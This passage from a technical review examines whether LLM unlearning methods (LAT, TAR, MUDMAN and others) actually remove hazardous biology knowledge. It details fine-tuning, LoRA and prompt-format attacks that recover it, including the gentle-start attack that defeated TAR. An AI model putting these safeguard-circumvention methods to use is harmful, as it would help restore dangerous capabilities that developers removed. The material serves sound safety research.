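The selection of checkpoints may explain why LAT began from a worse position in the later study. Che and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by an "unlearning score",

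$$S=\frac{\big[\text{WMDP}(M)-\text{WMDP}(M')\big]-\big[\text{utility}(M)-\text{utility}(M')\big]}{\text{WMDP}(M)-25\%}$$

where $M$ is the original model, $M'$ is the unlearned one, and utility is a weighted average of three general tests. The score rewards a large drop in hazardous knowledge and a small drop in everything else, and it ignores how the model behaves under attack. RMU scored 0.84 and RMU+LAT 0.73. The LAT model had kept slightly more of its general ability and more of the hazardous biology. A fairer comparison would match the two models on both before attacking them.

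The training settings may also have put LAT at a disadvantage. Che and colleagues list the same layers, learning rate, batch size and retention weight for RMU with and without LAT. Training against an attacker makes unlearning harder, so the same settings could well leave the LAT model less unlearned. Sheshadri and colleagues had warned that LAT was difficult to configure.

The attacks also differed in strength. The earlier study used two examples and at most 20 steps. Che and colleagues state that their fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, although their appendix lists some with 400 examples and 50 steps. They also report the best result from many attacks, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues ran one. LAT could plausibly slow down a very weak attacker but make no difference to a stronger one, which would fit both sets of results.

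The base models also differed, and Che and colleagues caution that models not derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct may behave differently. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous text out of training data, describes fine-tuning attacks as challenging to compare across papers because the models, data, batch sizes and other settings vary.

The later results are therefore poor evidence that LAT makes unlearning less robust, because they rest on one pair of models that were unequal before the attack. They are much better evidence that the knowledge was not removed. The survey *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) lists resistance to relearning among the improvements from methods like LAT. The experiments support at most a modest gain in resistance, and only against an attacker with very little data.

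### Which attacks succeed on the same models

Hardening can use only a few kinds of attack, so it matters whether resistance to one carries over to others. Che and colleagues examined this by checking which attacks tend to succeed on the same models. They made a table showing how many points each of the 11 attacks raised WMDP-Bio accuracy on each of the 65 models. They then used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying quantities from which the whole table could be approximately rebuilt. If all the attacks exploited one weakness to different degrees, a single number per model would be enough.

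Three components accounted for 89% of the variation. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. If they are right, a developer hardening a model might need to cover only a few broad kinds of weakness.

The most important component separates fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks. The five prompt attacks were strongly correlated with one another (0.78 to 0.97), while tampering attacks were less correlated with them and with one another. Attacks on hidden layers resembled prompt attacks more than LoRA resembled full fine-tuning. A developer who trains against perturbed activations might therefore expect some protection against prompt attacks, but has little reason to expect any against fine-tuning.

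This is indirect evidence about hardening, because the analysis shows which attacks succeed on the same models, not what would happen if a developer trained against one of them. There are also far fewer than 65 independent cases, since all but one of the models come in groups of eight from the same training method. The analysis gives more weight to models with high unlearning scores, so TAR, the one method that hardens against fine-tuning, has little effect on the result. Finally, Che and colleagues did not rescale the columns, which lets the attacks with the most variable effects dominate. Fine-tuning produced by far the largest gains, and that alone could help make it stand out.

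Fine-tuning is clearly the stronger attack in any case. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed its own prompt attack, which most of the team could not access. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

### Prompt attacks on LAT models

Among held-out attacks, LAT should protect best against prompts, since they also work through the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it protected well when they made Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter books. GPT-4 rated each model's familiarity with the books from 0 to 1. When the prompt included a summary of the series, the original model scored 0.575, the unlearned model 0.116 and the unlearned model with LAT 0.039. LAT also lowered the scores for questions in Spanish and for a jailbreak prompt.

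Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, reworded WMDP-Bio questions by turning them into poems or conversations, translating them, replacing technical terms, or putting irrelevant text in front. One of the models they tested, an RMU+LAT model released by Che and colleagues, scored 30.0% on the original questions and no more than 31.7% on any reworded version.

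The same rewordings worked on another model, so their failure here is somewhat informative. An ELM model from the same release went from 32.5% to 54.7% when irrelevant Hindi text was added. But plain RMU scored 27.3% on the original questions and at most 29.9% after rewording, so these tests revealed no weakness for LAT to repair.

Jang and colleagues suggest that the RMU+LAT model may resist attacks partly because it has lost general ability. It scored 50.1% on tinyMMLU, a short version of MMLU, against 53.3% for plain RMU. But tinyMMLU has only 100 questions, so a three-point gap is very weak evidence of such a loss.

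They also describe plain RMU as "successfully removing targeted knowledge". The fine-tuning results contradict this for RMU both with and without LAT. When Che and colleagues changed the weights of models from this release, scores rose back to 57% and 64%, so the models still had the knowledge when prompts failed to elicit it.

### Latent adversarial unlearning

A closely related method gives a more direct test of the step from activations to prompts. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, call it latent adversarial unlearning. They reason, as above, that any adversarial prompt has its effect through the hidden layers, so they train against a bounded perturbation there:

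$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\kappa}\;L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

$L$ is the usual prediction loss for the forgotten answer $y$, and $\kappa$ limits the perturbation. The attacker tries to lower this loss, while the developer trains the model to raise it. In practice, the attacker perturbs the fourth layer's activations, taking six steps per batch. The method can be added to gradient ascent or to negative preference optimisation (NPO).

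The unlearning targets in the tests were famous people, such as the novelist Stephen King, and answers were scored by how much their wording overlapped with the correct answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 76.9% on questions about the targets before unlearning, 40.3% after NPO and 15.5% after the hardened version. The hardened version also lowered scores more on questions about related subjects, which the model should still have been able to answer. The score on those questions was 87.6% before unlearning, 75.1% after NPO and 63.3% after the hardened version.

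Yuan and colleagues then attacked ten unlearned models with text strings optimised to bring the answers back. Scores rose nearly twice as much in the models without hardening as in the hardened ones. Hardening against perturbed activations therefore also helped against prompts, as the correlations between attacks would suggest, but the attack still recovered some answers from the hardened models.

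The attacker optimised each string on the test questions themselves, with the correct answers as targets. Some of the recovery may therefore come from the strings forcing the model to give those answers, rather than from knowledge it retained, which is the problem Feng and colleagues describe. This makes the result a better measure of resistance to attack than of remaining knowledge. The test also left the weights unchanged, so it stayed close to the class of attack used in training.

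Two further experiments make the removal hypothesis less plausible for this method. In one, the attacker took no optimisation steps, which left only a small random perturbation. The model trained this way still did worse on the forget-set questions than one trained without perturbation. So part of the benefit seems to come from training with noise, without the attacker having to find any hidden knowledge. Yuan and colleagues ran this comparison on only one unlearning target, so it needs repeating.

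In the other experiment, they unlearned news articles from Llama-2-7B-Chat and measured whether an outsider could still tell that the articles had been in the training data. A model passes if it scores between −5% and 5%. The original scored −99.8%, and the six hardened versions scored between −82.2% and −100%. The hardened versions still carried traces of the articles, though not necessarily the facts in them.

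### The limits of a norm ball

LAT trains only against perturbations shorter than $\epsilon$, which form a ball around the original activations. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, object that this ball is not guaranteed to contain every internal state that could produce harmful output. Their method doesn't limit the attacker in this way. The attacker retrains the lower third of the network to find new internal states that bring the unwanted behaviour back, while the developer trains the middle third to block them.

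The shape of the ball is also questionable. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a perturbation of a given length may be trivial in one direction and far outside the normal range in another. Sheshadri and colleagues call the usual limit "arguably unnatural" for this reason. When they rescaled the directions in their Harry Potter experiments, the unlearning was weaker but general performance suffered less.

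These directions may also help to explain why fine-tuning reverses unlearning so quickly. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured how the activations of Llama-3.1-8B moved during unlearning and relearning. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation on forget-set text. Unlearning moved the activations mainly along these, and relearning often undid more than 90% of that movement, while it reversed much less in the minor directions. Their simplified model of training gives the fraction recovered in direction $k$ after $T$ steps as

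$$R_k\approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations in that direction and $c$ is a constant. In the time it takes to undo 95% of the change in one direction, fine-tuning would undo only about 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Xiao and colleagues did not test LAT, but the perturbations it trains against can lie in both dominant and minor directions, and its objective does not favour unlearning changes that are hard to reverse. Restricting RMU to the minor directions barely helped by itself. After fine-tuning on other facts from the same field, plain RMU scored 49.8% on WMDP-Bio and the restricted version scored 48.7%. On the cybersecurity test, adding the restriction to a version of RMU that already filtered dominant directions out of its weight updates helped more, lowering the score after the attack from 50.5% to 43.3%. The geometry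 of the activations is probably part of the reason that fine-tuning works so well, but avoiding the dominant directions did not stop the attack.

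## Training against simulated fine-tuning

In the benchmark by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning restored most of the lost knowledge under every unlearning method except Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR for models whose weights anyone can download. Other defences against weight changes include sharpness-aware unlearning, which looks for weights that stay unlearned under small changes rather than simulating fine-tuning.

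Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the weights but only enough computing power for about 500 steps of fine-tuning. They don't consider prompt attacks. They acknowledge that attackers can eventually get around a defence like theirs, and that its purpose is to raise the initial cost of an attack. TAR therefore aims at the cost standard, though they describe the result as unlearning.

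### The two loops

Training has two phases. The first, Random Mapping, resembles RMU but gives each token its own fixed random direction and acts on every layer. By itself, it lowers the WMDP-Bio score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raise the score back to 61.6% on average.

The second phase nests one training loop inside another. Each of its 750 rounds goes as follows:

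1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps on forget-set text, sometimes after a stretch of retain-set text. This inner loop is the simulated attack.
2. At intervals along those 64 steps, test the copy on forget-set passages that the attacker did not train on, and work out which change to its weights would make it do worse.
3. Average these changes, throw the copy away, and apply the average to the original weights together with an update that preserves performance on the retain set.

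In symbols, the developer solves

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big(a(\theta);\,D_f\big)\big]\;+\;\lambda_{r}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\big(\theta;\,D_r\big)$$

where $a(\theta)$ is the model after the simulated attack $a$, and the tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model does badly on forget-set text. The retain loss combines ordinary next-token training with a penalty on activations that drift from their values at the start of this phase. The two $\lambda$s set the balance. Unlike the general formula for hardening, this one averages over sampled attacks instead of taking the worst.

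The awkward part is step 3, because the developer measures the loss at the end of the attack but has to change the weights at its beginning. Write the attacked weights as $\theta'=\theta+\Delta(\theta)$, where $\Delta$ is everything the attacker changed. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')\;=\;\Big(I+\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta'}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')\;\approx\;\nabla_{\theta'}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$$

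The derivative of $\Delta$ describes how the attacker's changes to the weights would differ if the attack started from slightly different weights. Computing it means differentiating through every step of the attack, which is impractical with billions of weights. TAR drops this derivative, a shortcut called a straight-through estimator, and so treats the attacker's changes as if they would be the same from any starting point.

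The training attack class for biology contained six attacks. They differed in text and learning rate, but all ran for 64 steps, used the same optimiser and updated all the weights.

### Cross-entropy and entropy

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ made a large difference. An attacker who fine-tunes on forget-set text is minimising cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the token that comes next. The natural defence is to reverse the sign and train the model to keep this loss high, which Tamirisa and colleagues tried with a cap on the loss. The model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the loss then dropped and stayed low. This is little use as a defence because an attacker keeps the weights from the end of the attack.

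They then switched to the entropy of the model's predictions,

$$H=-\sum_{v\in V}p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$ and $V$ is its vocabulary. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}=-H$, the attacked model eventually had high entropy along all 64 steps. Cross-entropy is high whenever the model confidently predicts the wrong token. Entropy is high only when the model has hardly any preference among tokens, and it reaches its maximum, about 11.76 for this vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, when all are equally likely.

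The resistance also lasted much longer than the simulated attacks. In one 1,000-step attack on forget-set text, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. A loss of 7 means the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 1 in 1,100. The same attack on a model unlearned with LLMU, a method related to gradient ascent, succeeded in under 20 steps. When Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulated attack from 8 steps to 64, the resistance lasted longer.

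None of this amounts to removal, because a model that had never read any virology would not have maximum entropy on a virology paper. It would still predict commas, common verbs and the word "the". The TAR model's predictions stayed close to uniform for about the first 200 steps of that 1,000-step attack, even though it was being trained on exactly this kind of text. Fine-tuning seems to have broken its ability to predict language there. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that wherever TAR kept the hazardous score low after an attack, the model's general score was low as well. They point out that this is the attacker's problem, which is fair as far as security goes. But the low hazardous score is ambiguous evidence of removal, since a broken model fails the test regardless of what its weights contain.

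In a control experiment, Tamirisa and colleagues skipped Random Mapping and ran only the second phase. The resulting model scored 47.3% on WMDP-Bio without any attack, so it still had much of the knowledge. Fine-tuning attacks meant to recover the knowledge instead lowered its score to an average of 35.5%, almost the same as the 35.2% for the full method. A model can therefore do very well on TAR's objective, which is to score poorly after an attack, while still answering the questions when it is not attacked. This does not prove that the full method keeps the knowledge, because Random Mapping might have erased it first. But fine-tuning largely reversed Random Mapping when it was used alone, so neither phase looks like a method of removal by itself.

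### Tests against up to 26 attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology model against 26 fine-tuning attacks and the chemistry and cybersecurity models against 24. They ran each attack for 500 steps and repeated it with three random seeds. The table gives accuracy on the matching part of the WMDP benchmark, with an average over all the attacks. General ability is accuracy on the MMLU subjects unrelated to the forgotten field.

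| Field | Original model | RMU, before and after attacks | TAR, before and after attacks | General ability, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

These post-attack scores are much lower than RMU's, but the attacks were mostly similar to those used in training. Of the 26 biology attacks, 20 used text from a dataset that the simulated attacker had also used, with variations in settings such as the optimiser, batch size and learning rate. Only two used a hazardous-biology dataset that was not used in the hardening.

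Results from an earlier version of the model show how much the choice of training attacks matters. That version was trained against simulated attacks that never combined retain-set and forget-set text, and two test attacks that did so raised its score to 58.7% on average. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step attack of this kind to the training, the figure fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. As they argue, this proves that developers can patch specific weaknesses. It also shows that the earlier version's resistance to fine-tuning on forget-set text did not carry over to attacks that mixed in retain-set text.

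Such a successful attack doesn't prove that the earlier model had kept the knowledge, because 500 training steps on biology text could teach some of it again.

### Repeating the same attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google first reran three of the original attacks on the published biology model. They ran each attack five times for 1,000 steps, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training text. The first version of the TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. All three reported results lay within the range that Qi and colleagues saw, but the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the score before unlearning. An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best model, so the best run is what matters for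 security.

Tamirisa and colleagues looked into this and found that a fault in a widely used software library had replaced their random seeds with a default. As a result, the test attacks went through their text only in orders also used in training. The model's resistance partly depended on data order, which few people would consider part of the training attack class. After correcting the fault, they saw the same variability, with resistance consistent across orders for 500 steps but unreliable by 1,000. Their revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps, whereas the first version, according to Qi and colleagues, claimed up to 5,000.

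Qi and colleagues also examined why some attacks had failed. In the first few steps, the gradients were enormous and the loss rose sharply. They suspect that these early updates damaged the model too badly for the rest of the attack to repair. So they tried starting the attack with much smaller updates. The loss then fell smoothly towards zero and the WMDP-Bio score largely recovered, consistently across runs and with about the same amount of computing.

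This looks a lot like the failure the entropy loss was supposed to fix. In the simulated attacks, the barrier extended across all 64 steps, but in real attacks, much of the protection again seems to come from an explosion at the start. The 26 attacks in the revised paper include a few with a gradual start, but none as gradual as the one Qi and colleagues designed, so the 35.2% average leaves out their most reliable attack.

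### Evidence that the knowledge remained

Two further experiments test more directly whether the knowledge was removed. The first changed only the prompt. On WMDP-Bio in its standard format, the first published TAR model scored 24.0%, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues added the special token that normally opens a text, it scored 39.8%. When they put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o extract the answers from its replies, it scored above 45%. These changes don't alter the weights or supply any biology, so the model must have kept much of the knowledge.

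Tamirisa and colleagues traced the fault to their data. A collection of instructions and answers in the retain set contained a significant amount of forget-set material, so they had been training the model to keep part of what it was supposed to forget. They cleaned the data and retrained with the same method. When Qi and colleagues took the retrained model's most probable option letter as its answer, it scored between 24.3% and 28.1% in every format, and reading its written replies no longer revealed more knowledge. The prompt result is therefore good evidence against the first model but not against TAR as a method.

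Qi and colleagues ran a second experiment on the retrained model, which they had also used for the repeated attacks above. They fine-tuned it only on biology passages from the retain set, which Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen as text the model should not forget. The WMDP-Bio score still largely recovered. Qi and colleagues argue that if the information had really been gone, training on text that does not contain it could not have brought it back.

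I find no better evidence against removal in TAR's case, but it is weaker than the ten-sample attack on Zephyr-7B.

It ran for 1,000 steps on a pool of 42,426 passages, which is enough text to teach a model something new. A language model had also sorted the passages by whether they concerned cellular biology, which is not the same subject area as WMDP-Bio, so some relevant facts may have stayed in the retain set. Even so, the pool is tiny next to the text from which Llama-3 first learned the subject, and most of the recovered score probably reflects knowledge the model had kept.

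### Fine-tuning with added matrices

Each of the six simulated attacks updated all the model's weights, whereas LoRA trains only small added matrices. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance to LoRA fine-tuning varies. Qi and colleagues found that a LoRA attack largely broke the defence, and note that the detailed results in the first TAR paper had already shown this.

The headline figure hid it because only 2 of the 28 attacks in that version used LoRA. The revised average of 35.2% over 26 attacks could hide the same thing, since two attacks could restore the full 70.5% if the other 24 averaged 32.3%. Qi and colleagues argue that a security test should emphasise the worst case, since attackers can choose the method that works.

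It is less clear why LoRA succeeds. One guess is that the added matrices, which normally start with a product of zero, change the model only slightly at first, and that this may avoid the early explosion in the same way as a gentler start. Tamirisa and colleagues expect that future work could easily fix such gaps by adding the missing attacks to the training. They may be right about LoRA, but such a fix covers only attacks that somebody has already thought of.

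### Slowing relearning without a simulated attacker

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, try to make relearning slow without simulating it. They start from a measure of how long the forgotten data takes to come back:

$$\text{RCD}=\int_0^{\infty}\big[\Phi(\theta_t)-\Phi(\theta^{*})\big]\,dt$$

Here $\Phi$ is the error on the forget set, $\theta_t$ is the model after relearning for time $t$, and $\theta^{*}$ is the model once relearning is complete. The integral is the area between the error curve and its final level, so it is large when the error stays high for long. In practice, the score is the sum of the error over 100 passes through the data. In one test on image classifiers, a model retrained without the forget set scored 44.9, while one given only further training on the retain set scored 4.3.

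If the attacker uses plain gradient descent and the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), Tran and Woo can prove an upper limit on this delay:

$$\text{RCD}\;\le\;\frac{s_{\max}}{s_{\min}}\,\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_U)-\mathcal{L}(\theta^{*})\big)$$

where $\theta_U$ is the unlearned model, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the forget set, and $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are the curvatures of the loss in its steepest and flattest directions. Their ratio, the condition number, matters because gradient descent needs small steps to stay stable in the steep direction and then crawls along the flat one. The formula suggests two ways to delay an attacker, and the method uses both. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, and a little random noise, mixed into the weights at every step, is supposed to raise the condition number. Training on the retain set repairs the damage elsewhere.

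The argument has an obvious gap, because raising an upper limit on the delay doesn't necessarily raise the delay itself. It also assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have. The method still worked on image classifiers, which relearned slowly under gradient descent and had accuracy close to that of a retrained model.

The advantage reversed when Tran and Woo tried to remove the ability of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce nudity. They could not train this model with plain gradient descent, so the relearning attack used Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. When they added both of their components, noise and gradient ascent, to two existing unlearning methods, the delay fell by about 4%, from 538 to 517 with one method and from 530 to 507 with the other.

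Tran and Woo attribute the reversal to Adam. This is plausible because Adam's scaling partly compensates for uneven curvature, the obstacle the method tries to create. But the experiment also changed the type of model and the task, so it can't isolate the optimiser's effect. The share of test images that a detector classified as nude fell from 41% to 33% with the first method and from 50% to 25% with the second. Although these models produced less of the unwanted material, they relearned it slightly faster, so their outputs were a poor guide to how easily it would return.

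### What resistance costs

In Che and colleagues' benchmark, TAR scored only 36% on WMDP-Bio after the best tampering attack, but its MT-Bench score was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.78 for the original model. They call its robustness "unremarkable" for this reason.

That is a little harsh, because damage alone does not make a model resistant. The model they unlearned with gradient difference was just as bad at conversation, scoring 0.13 on MT-Bench, yet tampering still brought it back to 67%. TAR's training against fine-tuning evidently contributes something beyond general damage. But Che and colleagues limited their fine-tuning attacks to 16 steps, far fewer than the 64 that TAR trains against. The scores above 60% came from attacks of 1,000 steps.

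The MT-Bench figure may also overstate the damage. Qi and colleagues measured 5.3 out of 10 for the retrained TAR model when the prompt began with the usual opening token and 2.3 when it did not, against 6.8 for the original model. Even with the token, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and the success rate on programming tasks fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. The model often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as what microbiology is. It also complied with harmful requests in general more often, with the rate on one test rising from 22.2% to 32.2%, perhaps because the new training had weakened its earlier training to refuse.

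Legitimate users can still adapt a TAR model to some extent. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biology model on economics texts, which raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP-Bio score by only two points. But they warn that a user whose data happens to include forget-set material could get a model that performs poorly.

Resistance is easy to achieve if usefulness doesn't matter. When Tamirisa and colleagues adapted SOPHON, a defence for small image models, to Llama-3, the average score after biology attacks was 28.3%, lower than TAR's, but general ability was 27.2%, barely above guessing. In TAR, the weight on the tamper-resistance loss controls the balance between the two goals. At a quarter of the final weight, general ability was 62.5% and the average score after attacks was 39.9%. Raising the weight to its final value lowered the score after attacks by 4.7 points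 and general ability by 7.8.

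## How a model can withstand its training attacks and keep the knowledge

An adversarially trained model may withstand the attacks used in its training because the knowledge is gone or because something now blocks access to it. Training against an attacker could plausibly help unlearning reach knowledge it would otherwise miss. But training can also produce resistance in several known ways without removing the knowledge.

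### The case for removal: waking dormant circuits

Ordinary unlearning can stall before it has erased much, because gradients change only the active parts of a network. Take a single neuron that contributes

$$v\,\max(0,\;w\cdot x)$$

to the next layer, where $x$ is the neuron's input, $w$ its incoming weights and $v$ its outgoing weights. Suppose that $v$ pushes the model towards answering "1948" when someone asks when the World Health Organization was founded. Unlearning can silence the neuron by shifting $w$ until $w\cdot x$ is negative on such questions. The gradient for $v$ is proportional to the neuron's output, which is now zero. The gradient for $w$ is zero too, because a small change to $w$ leaves the output at zero. More unlearning on the same questions therefore leaves $v$ intact. (Most language models use smoother functions, for which these gradients become very small instead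 of vanishing.)

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that simulated fine-tuning helps because ordinary unlearning makes the circuits behind the unwanted knowledge dormant, so gradients can no longer locate them. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on the forget set would reactivate the circuits in that copy. A gradient computed on the copy would then locate them, and applying it to the original model would continue the erasure. They say that nobody had proposed a mechanism before.

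Their method, MUDMAN, keeps one such copy for many steps and renews it periodically. The developer computes the unlearning gradient on the copy, rescales it to a constant length, and discards every component whose sign disagrees with the gradient for the retain set. The remaining components should lower performance on the forget set without hurting anything else.

The tests used three small models, the largest with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuning on the forget set as the attack. On WMDP-Bio, the attacker ended up with clearly worse performance when the developer had used the copy. In the other tests, the copy usually helped. Sondej and colleagues also report a 40% improvement over TAR, but most of that came from the sign filter, and they tested TAR without its first phase.

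A smaller experiment bears more directly on dormancy. If the copy is useful because its circuits are active, a developer should be able to replace it by locating the circuits once, in the original model, before unlearning suppresses them. Sondej and colleagues tried this when making a tiny model unlearn Python programming. It worked about as well as the full method at first but later fell behind, perhaps because the model had changed too much for the old gradient to be accurate. The hypothesis predicts this pattern. However, the copy made no difference when the target was a tendency to give cruel answers.

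Another result from Sondej and colleagues points towards concealment. The best matrices to train were the ones that can switch neurons off. Their explanation is that once a neuron is inactive, gradients cannot update its incoming or outgoing weights, "effectively preventing relearning". But this defence again relies on dormancy. The outgoing weights survive, and an attacker who uses gradients has the same trouble finding them as the developer had. An attack that raises the neuron's input another way could still switch it on. Sondej and colleagues leave open whether MUDMAN removes capabilities or makes them harder to recover, and say that fine-tuning on separate facts could settle the question.

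Two of the same researchers also propose a competing explanation to the dormancy hypothesis. Sondej and Yang (2025) argue in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that unlearning lowers the probability of an answer largely by damaging general representations that many facts share. In their example, an update that unlearned "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Fine-tuning on related text repairs the shared representations, and the facts that depend on them return.

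They ran 50 rounds of unlearning and then attacked each model by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning could recover accuracy lost after the loss on retained text had risen 0.1% above its starting value, but never accuracy lost before then. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it needs testing on other models. If the explanation holds, much of the returning knowledge was never erased, and the remedy is more selective unlearning. Their method filters out the shared representations and uses no attacker.

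### An illustration with one threshold

A toy example makes the alternative to removal concrete. It is only an illustration and doesn't describe any real network. Suppose that a model's readout for a statement is

$$\max(0,\; s+\delta-b)$$

where the signal $s$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, $b$ is a threshold, and $\delta$ is the attacker's push. Hardening uses attacks with $\delta$ up to 0.5. The table gives the readout for a true statement and then for a false one.

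| Weights | No attack | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning ($b=0.5$) | 0.5 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| Higher threshold ($b=1.5$) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Signal erased ($s=0$ for both, $b=0.5$) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Raising the threshold to 1.5 and erasing the signal both block every attack used in training, and they give the same training loss. At $\delta=1$, however, the model with the higher threshold has a readout of 0.5 for the true statement and 0 for the false one, so the attacker can tell which is true. If the signal has been erased, both readouts rise together, and the attacker can't tell the statements apart at any attack strength.

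Gradient descent would generally end up somewhere between these two solutions. Say the developer trains the signal for true statements and the threshold together, with equal step sizes, against attacks of strength $D$. Each step lowers the signal and raises the threshold by the same amount until the attacked readout reaches zero. At that point the gradient vanishes, and the remaining signal is

$$s_{\text{true}}=0.75-\frac{D}{2}$$

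Half the signal survives at $D=0.5$, a quarter at $D=1$, and none at $D=1.5$. So a stronger training attacker does produce removal here, much as the dormant-circuit hypothesis predicts. But at $D=2$ the signal is −0.25, which means true statements now score below false ones and the scores can again be used to tell them apart.

The outcome also depends on what the developer trains. Training against attacks of strength 0.5 is enough to erase the signal completely if only the signal can change, but no attack strength erases any of it if only the threshold can change.

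### The same question in a network that researchers can trace

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, found a similar dependence in networks they had trained. In their model, an encoder compresses 16 input features into four numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the features from them. Because four numbers cannot keep 16 features apart, some features share a direction. The researchers placed two features, A and B, at opposite ends of one direction, then trained the model to stop reporting B while still reporting everything else. They used no attacker, so their results concern suppression in general, not hardening.

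The detection score for B is the chance that an input containing B gets a higher output than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the encoder fixed, suppression lowered this score to 0.505. Restoring a single number, the bias of B's output, raised it to 0.815. This corresponds to the higher-threshold row of the toy, but the recovery was incomplete, since the repaired output detected only 35.5% of inputs containing B at a false alarm rate of about 1%.

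A second repair, taking the absolute value of the suppressed signal, raised the output more for A than for B, and the detection score fell to 0.159. An evaluator who checked only whether the output rose could easily mistake this for recovery.

Keeping the encoder fixed guarantees that B's signal survives, so it is more informative to let the encoder change. When the encoder learned at the same speed as the decoder, restoring the bias did not recover B (0.501), and a linear probe's score on the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible probe built from decision trees still detected B at 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression, so a weaker signal remained. It was also fragile, because adding a little noise to the four numbers reduced this probe to chance too.

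Samanta and colleagues traced the weakening mostly to the other 15 outputs. B is unrelated to them, so its signal acts as noise in the space they share. Under simplifying assumptions, the loss on the other outputs is

$$L(v)=L(0)+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\,v^{\top}Hv$$

where $v$ is B's direction in the compressed space, $\sigma_B^2$ is how much B varies, $n$ is the number of features, and $H$ measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Training on those outputs shrinks $v$ wherever they are sensitive to it and leaves it alone elsewhere. In the experiment, training only the other outputs reduced B's length from 0.2 to 0.0025.

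This suggests that ordinary retain-set training may erase some knowledge as a side effect, which would support the view that unlearning removes knowledge. But the model is a tiny autoencoder whose features are independent by design, unlike facts in a language model. The bias repair also needs a saved copy of the old value. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that unlearning in language models follows the same dynamics.

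### Suppression inside language models

In a language model nobody can trace every feature, but researchers can estimate whether unlearning has weakened the neurons that support an answer or strengthened ones that oppose it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, score each neuron by

$$A_i=h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the neuron's activation and $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the forgotten answer $y$ to the question $x$. A positive score means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative score means that it opposes it. Erasure should reduce the positive scores.

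In one study, researchers unlearned facts about celebrities from a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. For most of the common methods they tried, including gradient difference, opposition grew much more than support fell. Much of the new opposition was in the parts of the attention layers that determine which words the model connects.

A dormant neuron has an activation near zero, so its score is near zero even if its outgoing weights still carry the fact. A fall in positive scores may therefore reflect dormancy rather than erasure. The growth in opposition is better evidence that the model still holds the fact, since erasing it wouldn't require other neurons to counteract it.

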